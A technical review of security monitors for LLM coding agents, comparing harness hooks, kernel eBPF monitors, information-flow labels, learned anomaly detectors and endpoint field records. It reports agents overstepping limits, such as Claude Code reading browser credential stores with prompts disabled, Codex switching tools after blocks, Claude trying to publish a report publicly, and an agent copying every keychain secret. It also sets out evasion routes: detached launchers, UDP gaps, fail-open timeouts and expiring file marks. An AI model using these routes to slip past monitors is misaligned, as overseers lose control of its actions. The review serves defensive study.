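Monitors placed anywhere below the kernel miss actions taken through five paths: direct operations by the harness's own process, local helper programs, scheduled jobs, background processes, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. For example, the harness checks the command that starts a background process, but the process can wait until the tool call has finished and then write files or start other programs without another check.

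The matrix is too pessimistic in places. Toyoda and colleagues use Claude Code's Write and Edit tools as examples of direct operations that a harness's checks miss, but Claude Code can run a PreToolUse hook before either tool. A background process that opens a connection should also be subject to forced egress, because the restriction applies to the whole sandbox. But the matrix marks background processes as bypassed, presumably because most of what they can do isn't network traffic.

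Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining placements below the kernel adds information but no coverage. This follows from the matrix for the five paths. But adding forced egress to a harness's own checks would stop direct connections that those checks miss.

### Fifteen replayed actions

Toyoda and colleagues tested part of the matrix by replaying 15 fixed actions through Pi, an open-source agent harness. They used no language model, so every run contained the same actions. Seven were calls to tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or used the network directly.

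The independent kernel sensor was Tracee, and the controls under test could not change its settings. If a control reported denying an action, Tracee's record had to show that the action never took effect. Without this check, the only evidence that a control worked would be its own log.

The HTTP gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit evaluated only the tool calls sent over HTTP. Forced egress also prevented the two direct network actions. Putting local tool servers behind the gateway let it evaluate the remaining tool calls. The harness's own permission checks and the in-process engine each evaluated all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. Adding a gateway to the permission checks left the same eight actions unchecked.

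For the kernel placement, Toyoda and colleagues used ActPlane, which enforces rules through eBPF. It checked and allowed six actions, and denied one by killing a program as it started. The other eight bypassed it: all seven tool calls and a UDP send. (UDP is a way of sending data without first setting up a connection.)

ActPlane checked only 7 of the 15 actions, although 13 of the 15 paths are visible from the kernel. The figure of 13 assumes a hook for every relevant system call, and ActPlane doesn't have all of those hooks. At the kernel level, a call to a local tool server is just data written to a pipe. A monitor could intercept that write, but ActPlane did not evaluate any of the tool calls. It missed the UDP send because of a documented gap in its hooks. If the gap applies to UDP in general, it could also let data out through DNS lookups, which normally use UDP.

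The harness and ActPlane missed mostly different actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15, all but the UDP send. Forced egress apparently stopped the UDP send, since it prevented both direct network actions in the workload. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining harness checks with kernel monitoring, but they did not run the combination.

The 15 actions also cover only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls over a pipe, direct operations and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 rest on analysis of the designs. Of the five paths that escape every placement below the kernel, the runs tested only direct operations. They did not test the path that `npm install express` takes, where the harness starts a program in response to a tool call. Some of the actions started programs, but directly from the harness's process.

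Within those limits, the HTTP gateway had the same counts with OpenClaw as with Pi, and most placements had the same counts on two types of processor. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so an operator who depends on it should test it again after every system update.

### Why the kernel needs information from above

AARM divides actions into four groups. The first contains actions that are always forbidden, such as deleting a production database. The second contains actions that are normally allowed but wrong in context. For example, an agent may query customer records and may send email, but sending those records to an outsider is a leak. The third contains actions that are normally denied but right in context, such as deleting test data when the user has asked the agent to clean it up. The fourth contains actions that the system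 doesn't yet have enough information to judge, so it should wait for more.

Fixed rules in the kernel are enough for the first group, but the other three require knowledge of the user's request or the session's history. The specification therefore states that a kernel monitor alone cannot conform, and recommends using one as a backstop behind a gateway, an in-process engine or hooks supplied by the agent's vendor.

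AARM argues this from design and includes no experiments. It also rates kernel monitoring as the hardest placement to bypass, but the ActPlane run qualifies that rating. Code outside the kernel can't switch off a kernel hook, but an action can still avoid the monitor if no hook covers it.

AgentSight, the monitor built by Zheng and colleagues, is designed to supply the missing context without changing the harness. It links the model's traffic to kernel events by process ancestry, timing and matching text. For example, if the model's response contains an address and a descendant of the agent process connects to it a moment later, AgentSight links the connection to that response. It combines the linked events into a single trace and uses a second language model to judge whether the actions fit the agent's task.

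In the README attack described earlier, AgentSight merged 521 events into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because sending the list of user accounts to a server did not fit the task of building a C program. A kernel monitor alone would have recorded the file read and the connection, but not the instruction to build the program.

One detected attack is not enough to estimate a detection rate, and Zheng and colleagues report no false-positive rate. The second model works asynchronously, so the data may have left before it reaches a verdict. AgentSight is therefore better suited to alerts and investigation than to blocking. It would have to hold each action until the second model reached a verdict to block it, as Gopalakrishna's system does with connections.

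The extra monitoring added only 2.9% to the running time on average across three tasks, ranging from 0.4% for compiling a project to 4.9% for writing code. Each task ran three times with AgentSight and three times without it, so normal variation in the model's speed could account for some of the difference. These figures don't measure how long the second model takes to return a verdict.

### Which process belongs to the agent

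AgentSight can follow an agent's process tree only if it knows which process is the agent. Employees may run agents on company laptops without the security team knowing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether software can find such agents on Windows.

An experiment in November 2026 compared 12 synthetic agents with nine harmless workloads. Most of the agents kept a connection to a model service and sent harmless commands to a shell. Three of the workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted an ordinary service, such as Python's package index. The other six were developer tasks, such as downloading a repository or building a program.

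The first detector flagged any interpreter, such as Python or Node, that had a connection on port 443 and a shell among its children or grandchildren. The second applied the same test to any program.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter with a connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

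Both simple rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary `npm install` with an install script. On Canale's own computer, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer. A rule based only on the arrangement of processes and connections therefore can't reliably identify an agent and is a very poor basis for blocking.

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known model provider. The table counts an agent as found if the detector caught it in most of five runs, and it caught two of the agents in only three. They had also changed two of the detector's rules after seeing results from the same test, so the perfect score overstates its accuracy.

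The scans also took place seconds after each agent started, which made identification easier. Many providers share IP addresses with unrelated services, so Agent Detector needs the recent name lookup to tell which service a connection belongs to. Windows keeps that lookup only briefly. When agents held one connection open, Agent Detector could still identify the provider for two to five minutes with Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq, and for less than a minute with OpenAI. Agent Detector normally scans hourly, so it would usually miss these agents.

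Agent Detector detected an agent that connected intermittently in 15 of 40 scans at random times. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that used an unlisted relay to reach its model, and one inside WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows. Continuously recording lookups and program launches would help catch short-lived connections and processes, but a monitor running on Windows would still miss what happens inside the virtual machine.

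An accident during the test showed that attribution by process ancestry is easy to break. A coding agent was running the experiments and was therefore an ancestor of one of the test's tool servers. Agent Detector correctly attributed the server to the coding agent, but this spoiled the result. Canale and Soulis fixed the problem by starting each test program through a launcher that exited immediately, which left the program with no living ancestor. A hijacked agent could do the same to escape a monitor that only takes snapshots of running processes. AgentSight records each launch as it happens, so it should still be able to link the program to the agent.

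An operator can avoid much of this problem by deploying the agent in its own container or under its own user account. Everything that runs there then belongs to the agent, including background processes whose parents have exited. The monitor must still be able to observe that environment, and jobs that the agent hands to a service outside it need separate treatment.

### Microsoft Defender and the late verdict

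Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, security software for company computers, monitors AI agents through harness hooks. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Targets AI Era Threats* (2026) reported in July that Defender's protection for local agents on Windows was in public preview.

Defender scans the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's result for prompt injection. In an example from Microsoft, a coding agent opens a documentation page with hidden instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents to an outside address. Defender finds the injection in the tool's result, before the agent issues the harmful command. A network proxy would have nothing to examine until the agent tried to send the secrets.

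Microsoft describes these scans as quick checks at fixed points, rather than continuous monitoring of the agent's process. Like other harness hooks, they therefore miss what a command does after it starts running. Defender's alerts do include the process tree, which helps an analyst investigate afterwards.

The protection also covers fewer agents than the 20-plus local agents that Microsoft says Defender can discover. It started with only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Appel's *Configure AI Agent Runtime Protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* lists six supported applications. It also describes a newer option for some agents without hooks, such as OpenClaw, that inspects traffic between the agent and its model. This option doesn't support agents that use the newer HTTP/3 web protocol or certificate pinning, where a program accepts only particular certificates and so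 rejects an inspecting proxy.

Defender raises an alert but lets the action continue in audit mode, and stops the action in block mode. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few devices and reviewing alerts for one to two weeks before blocking anything. This is sensible because Microsoft's documentation gives no detection or false-positive rates for the feature.

Blocking also depends on the verdict arriving in time. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building hosted agents, can use Defender or another company's product to check tool calls before they run. It sends the checker the user's message, recent conversation, earlier tool results and the call's proposed inputs. In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent adds an outside address as a hidden recipient. The checker can compare the request with the recipients and block the email.

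The checker has one second to return a verdict. If it doesn't, the agent sends the email anyway by default. Microsoft lets administrators choose to block instead when the checker is late or returns an error. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* confirms that this setting applies to timeouts, although a note on Microsoft's page says without qualification that the tool runs after one second.

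Copilot Studio's default of allowing an action when the checker times out is risky because a checker may be slowest when it has the most text to examine. An attacker might be able to exploit this by filling the conversation with long documents. Copilot Studio offers denial on timeout, as AARM requires, but AARM also forbids any mode that fails open. An operator who wants to follow the specification would have to change the default.

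Microsoft doesn't document what happens when Defender's verdict on a local agent's call is late. Claude Code normally continues after a hook times out. According to Anthropic, a call still goes through the usual permission checks when a hook returns no decision. If the verdict is late, the user might therefore see an ordinary approval prompt, but a command that the user's rules already allow would run. Unless Defender configures its hook to fail closed, block mode can't guarantee that every call waits for a verdict.

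## Experiments with rules that link reads, commands and connections

A check that always finishes in time can still be wrong if it evaluates each event alone. When `curl` connects to an unfamiliar host, it may be fetching a file for a build. If it has just read a file of passwords, it is more likely to be stealing them. Neither event alone is proof of theft, because ordinary programs routinely read passwords and open connections. A monitor has to keep a record of the read until the connection happens, even when the data passes through several programs and files first.

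Information-flow tracking does this with labels. A label on a process or file means that data from a particular source may have reached it. The monitor copies the label to another process or file whenever the data could have moved there.

### The `.env` rule, event by event

Many projects keep passwords and access keys in a text file called `.env`. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, give "Data read from .env must not reach the network" as an example of the instructions that projects write for their agents. ActPlane is the kernel monitor that Toyoda and colleagues included in their replay tests. In its rule language, the instruction could look like this:

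```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"
rule env-stays-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "Data read from .env must not reach the network."
```

Suppose a hijacked agent tries to steal the file in two separate tool calls.

| Step | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A shell script reads `.env` | The shell gets the label SECRET |
| 2 | The shell starts `base64` to encode the text | `base64` inherits the label |
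| 3 | `base64` writes `/tmp/build.log` | The file gets the label |
| 4 | In a later tool call, the harness starts `curl` | `curl` has no label |
| 5 | `curl` reads `/tmp/build.log` | `curl` gets the label |
| 6 | `curl` tries to connect to `files.example.net` | The kernel refuses |

ActPlane stores each set of labels as a string of 64 bits, one per label, and combines two sets with a bitwise OR. When a process reads a file, it gains the file's labels, and when it writes to a file, the file gains the process's labels. Labels only accumulate, so encoding or renaming the data doesn't remove them. The shell and `curl` are separate children of the harness, so the process tree alone would not connect `curl` to the theft, but the temporary file links the two processes.

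The rule depends on the order of steps 5 and 6. A program that connects before it reads the secret will already have passed a check on new connections. The monitor also needs a hook for the kind of traffic involved, and ActPlane missed a UDP send in the earlier replay.

### A legitimate task that the same rule stops

Suppose the user asks the agent to check that the Express server can log in to the team's hosted database. Node starts the server, reads the password from `.env` and tries to connect to the database. The kernel blocks the connection, even though the project keeps the password in `.env` for this purpose.

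ActPlane's rules can fix this case by exempting the database with an `unless target` condition, but a connect call contains a numeric address, so someone has to update the exception if the database's address changes. *SafeFlow* (2026) offers a more general solution for systems of several agents. Its labels keep spreading until an explicit release rule confirms that the task needs the transfer and that the recipient is authorised. A model's explanation can't clear a label, which matters because a hijacked model could easily invent a good reason.

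Labels also spread to harmless data, which is called over-tainting. If the server writes an access log after reading `.env`, the log gets the label even if it contains no password. Any program that later reads the log loses its network access too.

The harness is harder to handle because it needs the network for each request to the model. If it reads `.env` with its own file tool, it gets the label and can no longer connect, so the agent stops working. Exempting the model provider's address fixes this, but every command the harness starts still inherits the label, so `npm install` fails for the rest of the session. If the operator instead exempts the harness from labels, the model can put the password in a new `curl` command, which has no label because it has never read a secret file.

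*AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same trade-off for an agent's memory. Labelling a whole session misses nothing, but a single untrusted web excerpt makes most of the memory unusable. Labelling each item separately is practical, but an attacker may get an item mislabelled by disguising where it came from.

ActPlane lets whoever wrote a rule clear that rule's labels. The paper also suggests starting a fresh subprocess to get rid of inherited labels. That seems to conflict with its principle that children inherit labels, and if an agent could clear labels this way at will, so could an attacker.

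### What developers ask of their agents

Zheng and colleagues studied how often developers need rules that span several events. They examined 64 popular repositories containing CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md files, which hold instructions for coding agents. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements and classified them, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 (about 64%) were policies that require, forbid or restrict an action.

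| What a monitor needs to check the policy | Share of 1,361 policies |
|---|---|
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% |
| Several linked events | 16% |
| The contents of a file | 38% |
| Judgement of reasoning or style | 17% |

Policies that need several events are therefore a minority, but 81% of the repositories had at least one. Most cover development routine, such as running the tests before committing, rather than theft. When an agent translated the 607 policies in the first two rows into ActPlane rules, network operations made up less than 1% of the result, so the 16% doesn't indicate what share of attacks would need a linked rule.

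Missing context is the more common difficulty. Of the 1,127 policies that a system could observe, 73.6% needed knowledge of the project or the current task before they could become rules. For example, a kernel cannot check "Run the full test suite" until someone supplies the test command. Among policies that link several events, 95% needed such knowledge.

ActPlane has an agent write the rules, since the agent already reads the repository. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote rules that compiled for all 607 policies, at an average cost of 2.8 cents each. But a rule that compiles can still be too broad or too narrow, and this was the main source of error in the next test.

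### Refusals that explain themselves

ActPlane can notify the agent, block an operation before it happens, or kill the process. Each rule includes a reason, which the harness passes to the model. An agent that tries to commit untested code receives an instruction to run the tests first, whereas an ordinary sandbox returns only an error code.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with 38 rules from 15 repositories. For each rule, Codex wrote two traces that complied but came close to a violation, and three that broke the rule directly, through a script, or with the violation hidden in an innocent-looking file. The tested agent then had up to five more steps to correct itself. A language model judged the outcomes.

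| System | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant traces wrongly interrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks labels between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The explanations made most of the difference. Both versions of ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations, but agents complied after 97.7% of detections with an explanation and only 31.4% without one. Davidovich and colleagues had left open whether explanations help, since their proxy returned only error codes. Telling a cooperative agent why it was refused clearly helps, but it might also help a hijacked agent find another route, which this test did not examine.

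The 18 false positives are 24% of the compliant traces, and overly broad rules caused 17 of them. Ordinary work should produce fewer because these traces were deliberately difficult, but 24% is still a poor result for automatic blocking. The version without explanations probably looks better here because most ActPlane rules only notify, and a notification with no message has no effect on the agent.

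After one round of corrections to the rules, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 violations it had missed. The researchers reran only those 28, so it's unclear whether the broader rules interrupted legitimate work more often.

### The 361-task safety test

A second experiment used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that an agent can complete only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Before each task, Codex read the task description and wrote rules for that task. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%) before the harm was complete. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

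Some of the 28 misses involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane isn't designed to evaluate. Others were changes inside a service, such as a database update. Codex had written suitable rules for these, but ActPlane had no hook that covered them.

The 74% figure is more relevant to harmful requests than to prompt injection. The task descriptions asked for the unsafe actions, so the model writing the rules could often see in advance which files and commands to restrict. When an attacker hides instructions in a web page, the task description doesn't reveal the unsafe actions.

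### What the tracking costs

ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to a build of the Linux kernel, both with 32 rules loaded. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these runs.

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing monitor, reports much higher overhead for ActPlane. On programs that do little except open and read files, ActPlane added 33% to 61% in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical machine, while ContractWarden added 12% to 13% and 36% to 62% respectively. These results are compatible with the lower figures, which are more relevant to most agents. An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so a few extra microseconds per file barely matter, whereas a program that opens a million files incurs that delay a million times.

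### Marking the secret instead of writing a rule

ContractWarden replaces the rule language with three choices. For each file or folder on a list, a person selects "allow", "deny" or "no_egress". Choosing "no_egress" lets the agent read the file but removes network access from any process the data may have reached. A model can suggest the choices, but a person must confirm every one. The agent's process then waits until the kernel has installed them, so no untrusted code runs unprotected.

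For `.env`, the person would choose "no_egress". The restriction then follows the data through child processes, files, pipes and local sockets, much as in the table above. ContractWarden also checks each attempt to send data, not just new connections. In one test, a process opened a connection and sent data, then read a protected file and tried to send again. The kernel refused the second send, which a rule that checks only `connect` would have allowed.

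Cui and colleagues wrote 19 tests of this kind and ran each 30 times, and ContractWarden passed all 570 runs. The repeated runs show that it behaves consistently, but they cover only 19 situations. ActPlane fully passed nine of the same tests in one run each. However, the tests came from ContractWarden's threat model and left out things only ActPlane can do, such as requiring tests before a commit.

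None of the 19 tests measured how much ordinary work the restriction stops, and it could be a lot. ContractWarden can't permit particular destinations, so the database check would fail, with no way to add an exception. An ordinary task also can't release a label. "No_egress" therefore suits files that should never leave the machine, but is too restrictive for a password that a program needs to log in somewhere.

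ContractWarden also depends on the person's choices, which the researchers did not study. People confirm these choices before the task starts, so there should be fewer prompts than with command-by-command approval. But if someone forgets to list a second copy of the password, ContractWarden doesn't protect that copy.

### Following the agent's files after it has finished

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks the agent's process rather than a sensitive file, then records where the agent's influence spreads. It blocks nothing and doesn't yet track network traffic, so it could not enforce the `.env` rule on its own.

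It passes on a mark in four ways: from a parent process to its child, from a process to a file it writes, from a file to a process that reads it, and from a child back to its parent when the child exits. ContractWarden deliberately omits the last one because a false link in a blocking system could cut off a harmless program, whereas in a record it would waste some of an investigator's time.

In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file, which another process renamed. An unrelated monitoring script then read the file. Langfuse, a tool that logs an agent's model and tool calls, could not trace the chain past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the software and two types of processor. Its overhead was between 0.2% and 3.5%. This approach could help with jobs that an agent hands to a scheduler, where tracing by process ancestry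 fails, as long as the agent passes them a file.

Agent-Warden's file marks exist only in memory, so they disappear after a restart or when the kernel drops its cached record of the file. ContractWarden uses the same kind of storage and probably has the same weakness. An attacker could copy a secret to a temporary file and wait for the file's mark to disappear.

### Running a command before deciding on it

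The largest test of linked rules comes from a team mostly at Google DeepMind. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each command in a disposable copy of the filesystem and records its system calls while a proxy holds outgoing requests. If the actions satisfy the policy, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

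In the paper's main example, an agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command. Tether refuses this time because the report now has the inventory's label.

Tether also labels the model's context. Printing a file to the screen changes the context's label, because the model can now read the text and repeat it, while copying one file to another changes only the second file's label. This addresses the case where the model types a password into a new command, without restricting the network every time a program touches a confidential file.

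Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks of system administration and software work. For comparison, they ran an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless sessions flagged (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
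| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

These false-positive rates count whole sessions, so they can be compared with rates of interrupted tasks. Fifty of Tether's 74 false positives were edits to protected system files that the task hadn't requested, such as those made during a package installation. Seven were connections to undeclared hosts. A person might have wanted to review some of these anyway.

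The other 17 came from reading secrets by accident. An agent that searches a project with `grep -r` opens every file in it, including `.env`. The system calls don't show whether any of the password ended up in the result, so Tether treats it as if it did and blocks later actions. Searching a whole project is routine for a coding agent, so any system that tracks whole files will have this problem.

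The perfect detection rate covers only attacks that Tether can model. The researchers excluded sessions with background processes or database queries, and attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as planting bad code in a file the agent may edit. They estimate that 22% to 28% of sessions, depending on the benchmark, require judging content, which no monitor of this type can do. A stricter policy can catch many of the other excluded sessions by prohibiting background processes and database connections, but the check of the team's database would then fail again.

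The 4.7% may also be optimistic, because new tasks won't have had the same preparation. The team refined the policy on benchmark sessions until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, and set each task's permitted paths and hosts from its description.

### Learning the usual order of tool calls

All these systems need someone to specify what is sensitive or forbidden. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead learns what an agent normally does from logs of its tool calls. It works out which tools normally come before others and splits long sessions into short sequences. A language model then summarises the conditions for each sequence, for example that patients with knee or arm pain are sent to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one whose conditions don't fit, such as a patient with back pain being sent to psychiatry.

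The researchers built two agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. Each agent had 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions made calls in an unfamiliar order, and the other half used a familiar order with the wrong content. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the detection rate.

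| Language model used by TraceAegis | Clinic: precision / recall | Purchasing: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.2% / 93.3% | 76.7% / 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.7% / 94.0% | 98.9% / 86.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.8% / 96.7% | 88.3% / 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7% / 97.0% | 94.0% / 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.7% / 96.3% | 93.0% / 93.3% |

In the purchasing tests, TraceAegis caught every session whose steps were in an unfamiliar order, whichever model it used. It was worse at detecting sessions with wrong content, missing 20 of 150 with DeepSeek and 86 of 150 with Gemma.

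Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a company's vulnerability-scanning agent, where it detected 132 of 140 planted changes to the sequence of steps. In one of these changes, a malicious configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying the results. No single call looked harmful, so the useful evidence was the order of the calls. Liu and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate for this trial.

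Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) point out in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that about half the sessions in the main test were abnormal. Real attacks are much rarer. The best clinic result implies that TraceAegis flagged about 3.3% of normal sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would fall from 96.7% to about 37%, or roughly 1.7 false alarms for every correct one. That might be acceptable for a team reviewing alerts, but it would be irritating if every alert triggered an automatic block.

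New tasks are a bigger problem. Both agents in the main test follow a fixed workflow, whereas coding agents hardly ever repeat a command line exactly. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much other learned detectors depend on familiar tasks. It used AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless session, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that used tool names and other metadata scored 0.898 when training and test sessions shared tasks, but 0.640 when the tasks were new. Adding the text of the calls raised the score on new tasks to 0.891.

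Detectors did even worse on a different benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one collection of agent sessions and tested them on another, and all scored between 0.47 and 0.52. One of the same designs reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second collection. Neither study tested TraceAegis, but it also learns from particular tools and workflows, so there is little reason to expect it to transfer well.

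### Who may write the rules and who maintains them

Written rules also need updating when tasks change, but it is usually easier to see what to update. If the `.env` rule blocks a connection to the database, an operator can add the database to the allowed destinations. When a learned baseline flags a new workflow, someone has to collect normal examples, make sure they contain no attacks, and retrain the baseline.

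Maintaining written rules is still a lot of work. Tether's policy has 24 rules plus long lists of exceptions, and Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an older Linux access-control system, took about five years to develop. They used a language model to draft and revise their rules, and proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the resulting rules enforce certain guarantees, such as that secret data never leaves the machine. The proofs assume that Tether interprets system calls correctly. In early attack tests it sometimes misinterpreted them, partly because it missed hard links, which give one file a second name. The attack success rate fell from 40% to zero after two rounds of fixes.

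A prompt injection can influence any rules the agent writes. ActPlane therefore separates rules loaded before the agent starts from those added later. The agent can add restrictions for itself and its sub-agents, but it can't remove or weaken the earlier ones. A hijacked agent could write useless rules, but the `.env` rule would still apply if an operator had loaded it first. Rules that protect secrets should come from a person or a separate process that hasn't read any untrusted material. Agent-written rules are useful for reminding a cooperative agent to run its tests.

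## What legitimate agents look like in endpoint records

Most of the false-positive rates so far come from test sets, replayed sessions or one vendor's own staff. Companies also run endpoint security software on their employees' computers. It records which programs start, which files they touch and where they connect, and it blocks patterns associated with intruders. Security companies wrote many of its blocking rules before coding agents existed, so the records show what happens when ordinary agent work is checked against rules designed for human attackers.

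### One week of Windows records

*When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, covers seven days in June 2026 on its customers' Windows machines. Sophos looked at rule hits from programs that AI agents had started, directly or indirectly, and counted unique machines, so an agent that sets off the same rule a hundred times on one laptop counts once.

Credential access (trying to get stored passwords or tokens) made up 56.2% of the hits on Sophos's blocking rules, and execution (running code in ways typical of attackers) made up 28.8%. Sophos also has silent rules, which record an action without stopping it. Evasion (hiding from security software) made up 38.5% of the hits on the silent rules, and command and control (the traffic attackers use to direct a compromised machine) made up 34.0%. Agents set off these rules by making network calls, starting child processes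 and writing command lines that resemble those of attackers.

The rule behind 42.6% of the blocked credential access detects programs that decrypt the browser's saved credentials through DPAPI, a Windows function that unlocks secrets stored under the user's account. In one example, Claude Code was using GStack, a popular add-on that lets agents control a browser, and GStack started PowerShell to decrypt the browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless browser automation but still thinks blocking it was right. That seems correct, because a thief would run the same command, and the record doesn't show what the agent meant to do with the decrypted data.

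In another case that looks worse, Claude Code shut down the user's browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's credential stores, and listed the entries in Windows Credential Manager. Someone had started it with the flag that turns off permission prompts. Sophos says the listing alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call.

Other hits came from outdated rules. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to detect malicious PowerShell that was lightly obfuscated with a particular string-formatting trick. Agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting for harmless reasons, and Sophos has already tightened the rule. About 4.1% of blocking hits involved programs with a low reputation, meaning that Sophos had little evidence they were safe, but none appeared malicious. A program that an agent has just compiled has no reputation, so I expect this kind of rule to keep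 flagging ordinary builds.

Sophos also blocked Cursor, an AI code editor, when it used PowerShell to write a script into the Windows startup folder. The filename suggested that the script launched an application called EZConvert, but Sophos couldn't confirm this without the script's contents.

### Codex and the Python installer

Attackers often use programs that come with the operating system, known as living-off-the-land binaries, because security software may recognise tools they bring themselves. Two common examples on Windows are `certutil`, which manages security certificates, and `bitsadmin`, which manages background transfers. Both can also download files.

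In the Sophos records, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org. It first used `certutil` at 06:47:35, and a rule blocked it. One second later it tried again with a different output path. About ten minutes after that it tried several more variations, then switched to `bitsadmin`, which a different rule blocked. Every attempt used the same address on the genuine Python site.

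Defenders used to treat a change of method after a block as a sign of a live attacker. A simple malicious script stops when one of its fixed steps fails, so a new method suggested that a person had read the error and tried something else. Legitimate agents also change methods routinely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after someone denies a permission request. Davidovich and colleagues found the same persistence when their proxy blocked package servers.

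A hijacked agent will also keep trying after a failure, so switching methods doesn't prove that an agent is legitimate. The difference between attempts is more informative. Codex changed the program but kept the destination. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt, which would have given the report to a different audience. A monitor could separate these two cases by comparing destinations before and after a failure, but not by counting failed methods. It would still need to judge the destination itself, since an attacker can also keep retrying a malicious address.

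### How much one week can establish

Sophos calls its study a "first-pass, short signal dump", and it covers only one vendor, one operating system and one week. It doesn't report how many machines ran agents without triggering a rule, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate. The percentages are shares of rule hits and don't measure how often agents access credentials in general. Sophos also inferred the agents' intentions from the records, and where a rule blocked an action, nobody could observe what would have happened next.

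The sample may also be very small. Sophos published no counts, but its rounded percentages limit the possible totals. The smallest total that gives 56.2%, 28.8% and 4.1% is 73 machines, 41 of them for credential access. The smallest total that fits its four credential rules is 47. Larger totals also fit, but percentages from thousands of machines would rarely match totals this low by chance. I suspect the blocking results come from dozens of machines, or perhaps a few hundred. They are good evidence that these collisions happen but weak evidence of their proportions.

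### Other field data from 2026

A larger set of records shows a similar pattern. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts that companies' security teams received through Intezer, which sells automated alert handling. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) involved AI tools. Fishbein classified 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as real risks without an attack, and 0.02% as real attacks.

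That last figure is only about 15 alerts. The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait, and none came from an organisation's own agent. The data don't include hijacked agents that set off no alert, but they show that little of the current alarm about agents corresponds to an intrusion.

Severity labels didn't help much in telling threats from benign activity. One rule at one customer produced 55% of alerts with a "critical" verdict. It flagged `Expand.exe`, a Windows program for unpacking files, as a tool for moving between machines, but a coding agent was using it to set up a shell environment. The genuine installer for Claude's desktop application set off a rule named "Ransomware Operations detected". Across the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign.

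The 5.8% deserves more attention than the noise. It includes an agent that copied every secret in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file because it needed one token, and an AI code editor that opened a tunnel from the developer's machine to the public internet. Neither case involved an attacker. Agents running without permission prompts accounted for most of the risk and were also the largest single source of false positives. A rule that detects the flag for disabling prompts is therefore useful for finding risky setups but poor at finding attacks.

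Real attacks are more common among cases that reach human investigators. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 cases that the company's analysts had tagged as AI-related in the year to June 2026. It confirmed 34 as adversarial, while 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off behavioural rules. The other 27 only happened to contain an AI keyword. Nearly all the attackers were distributing fake AI software.

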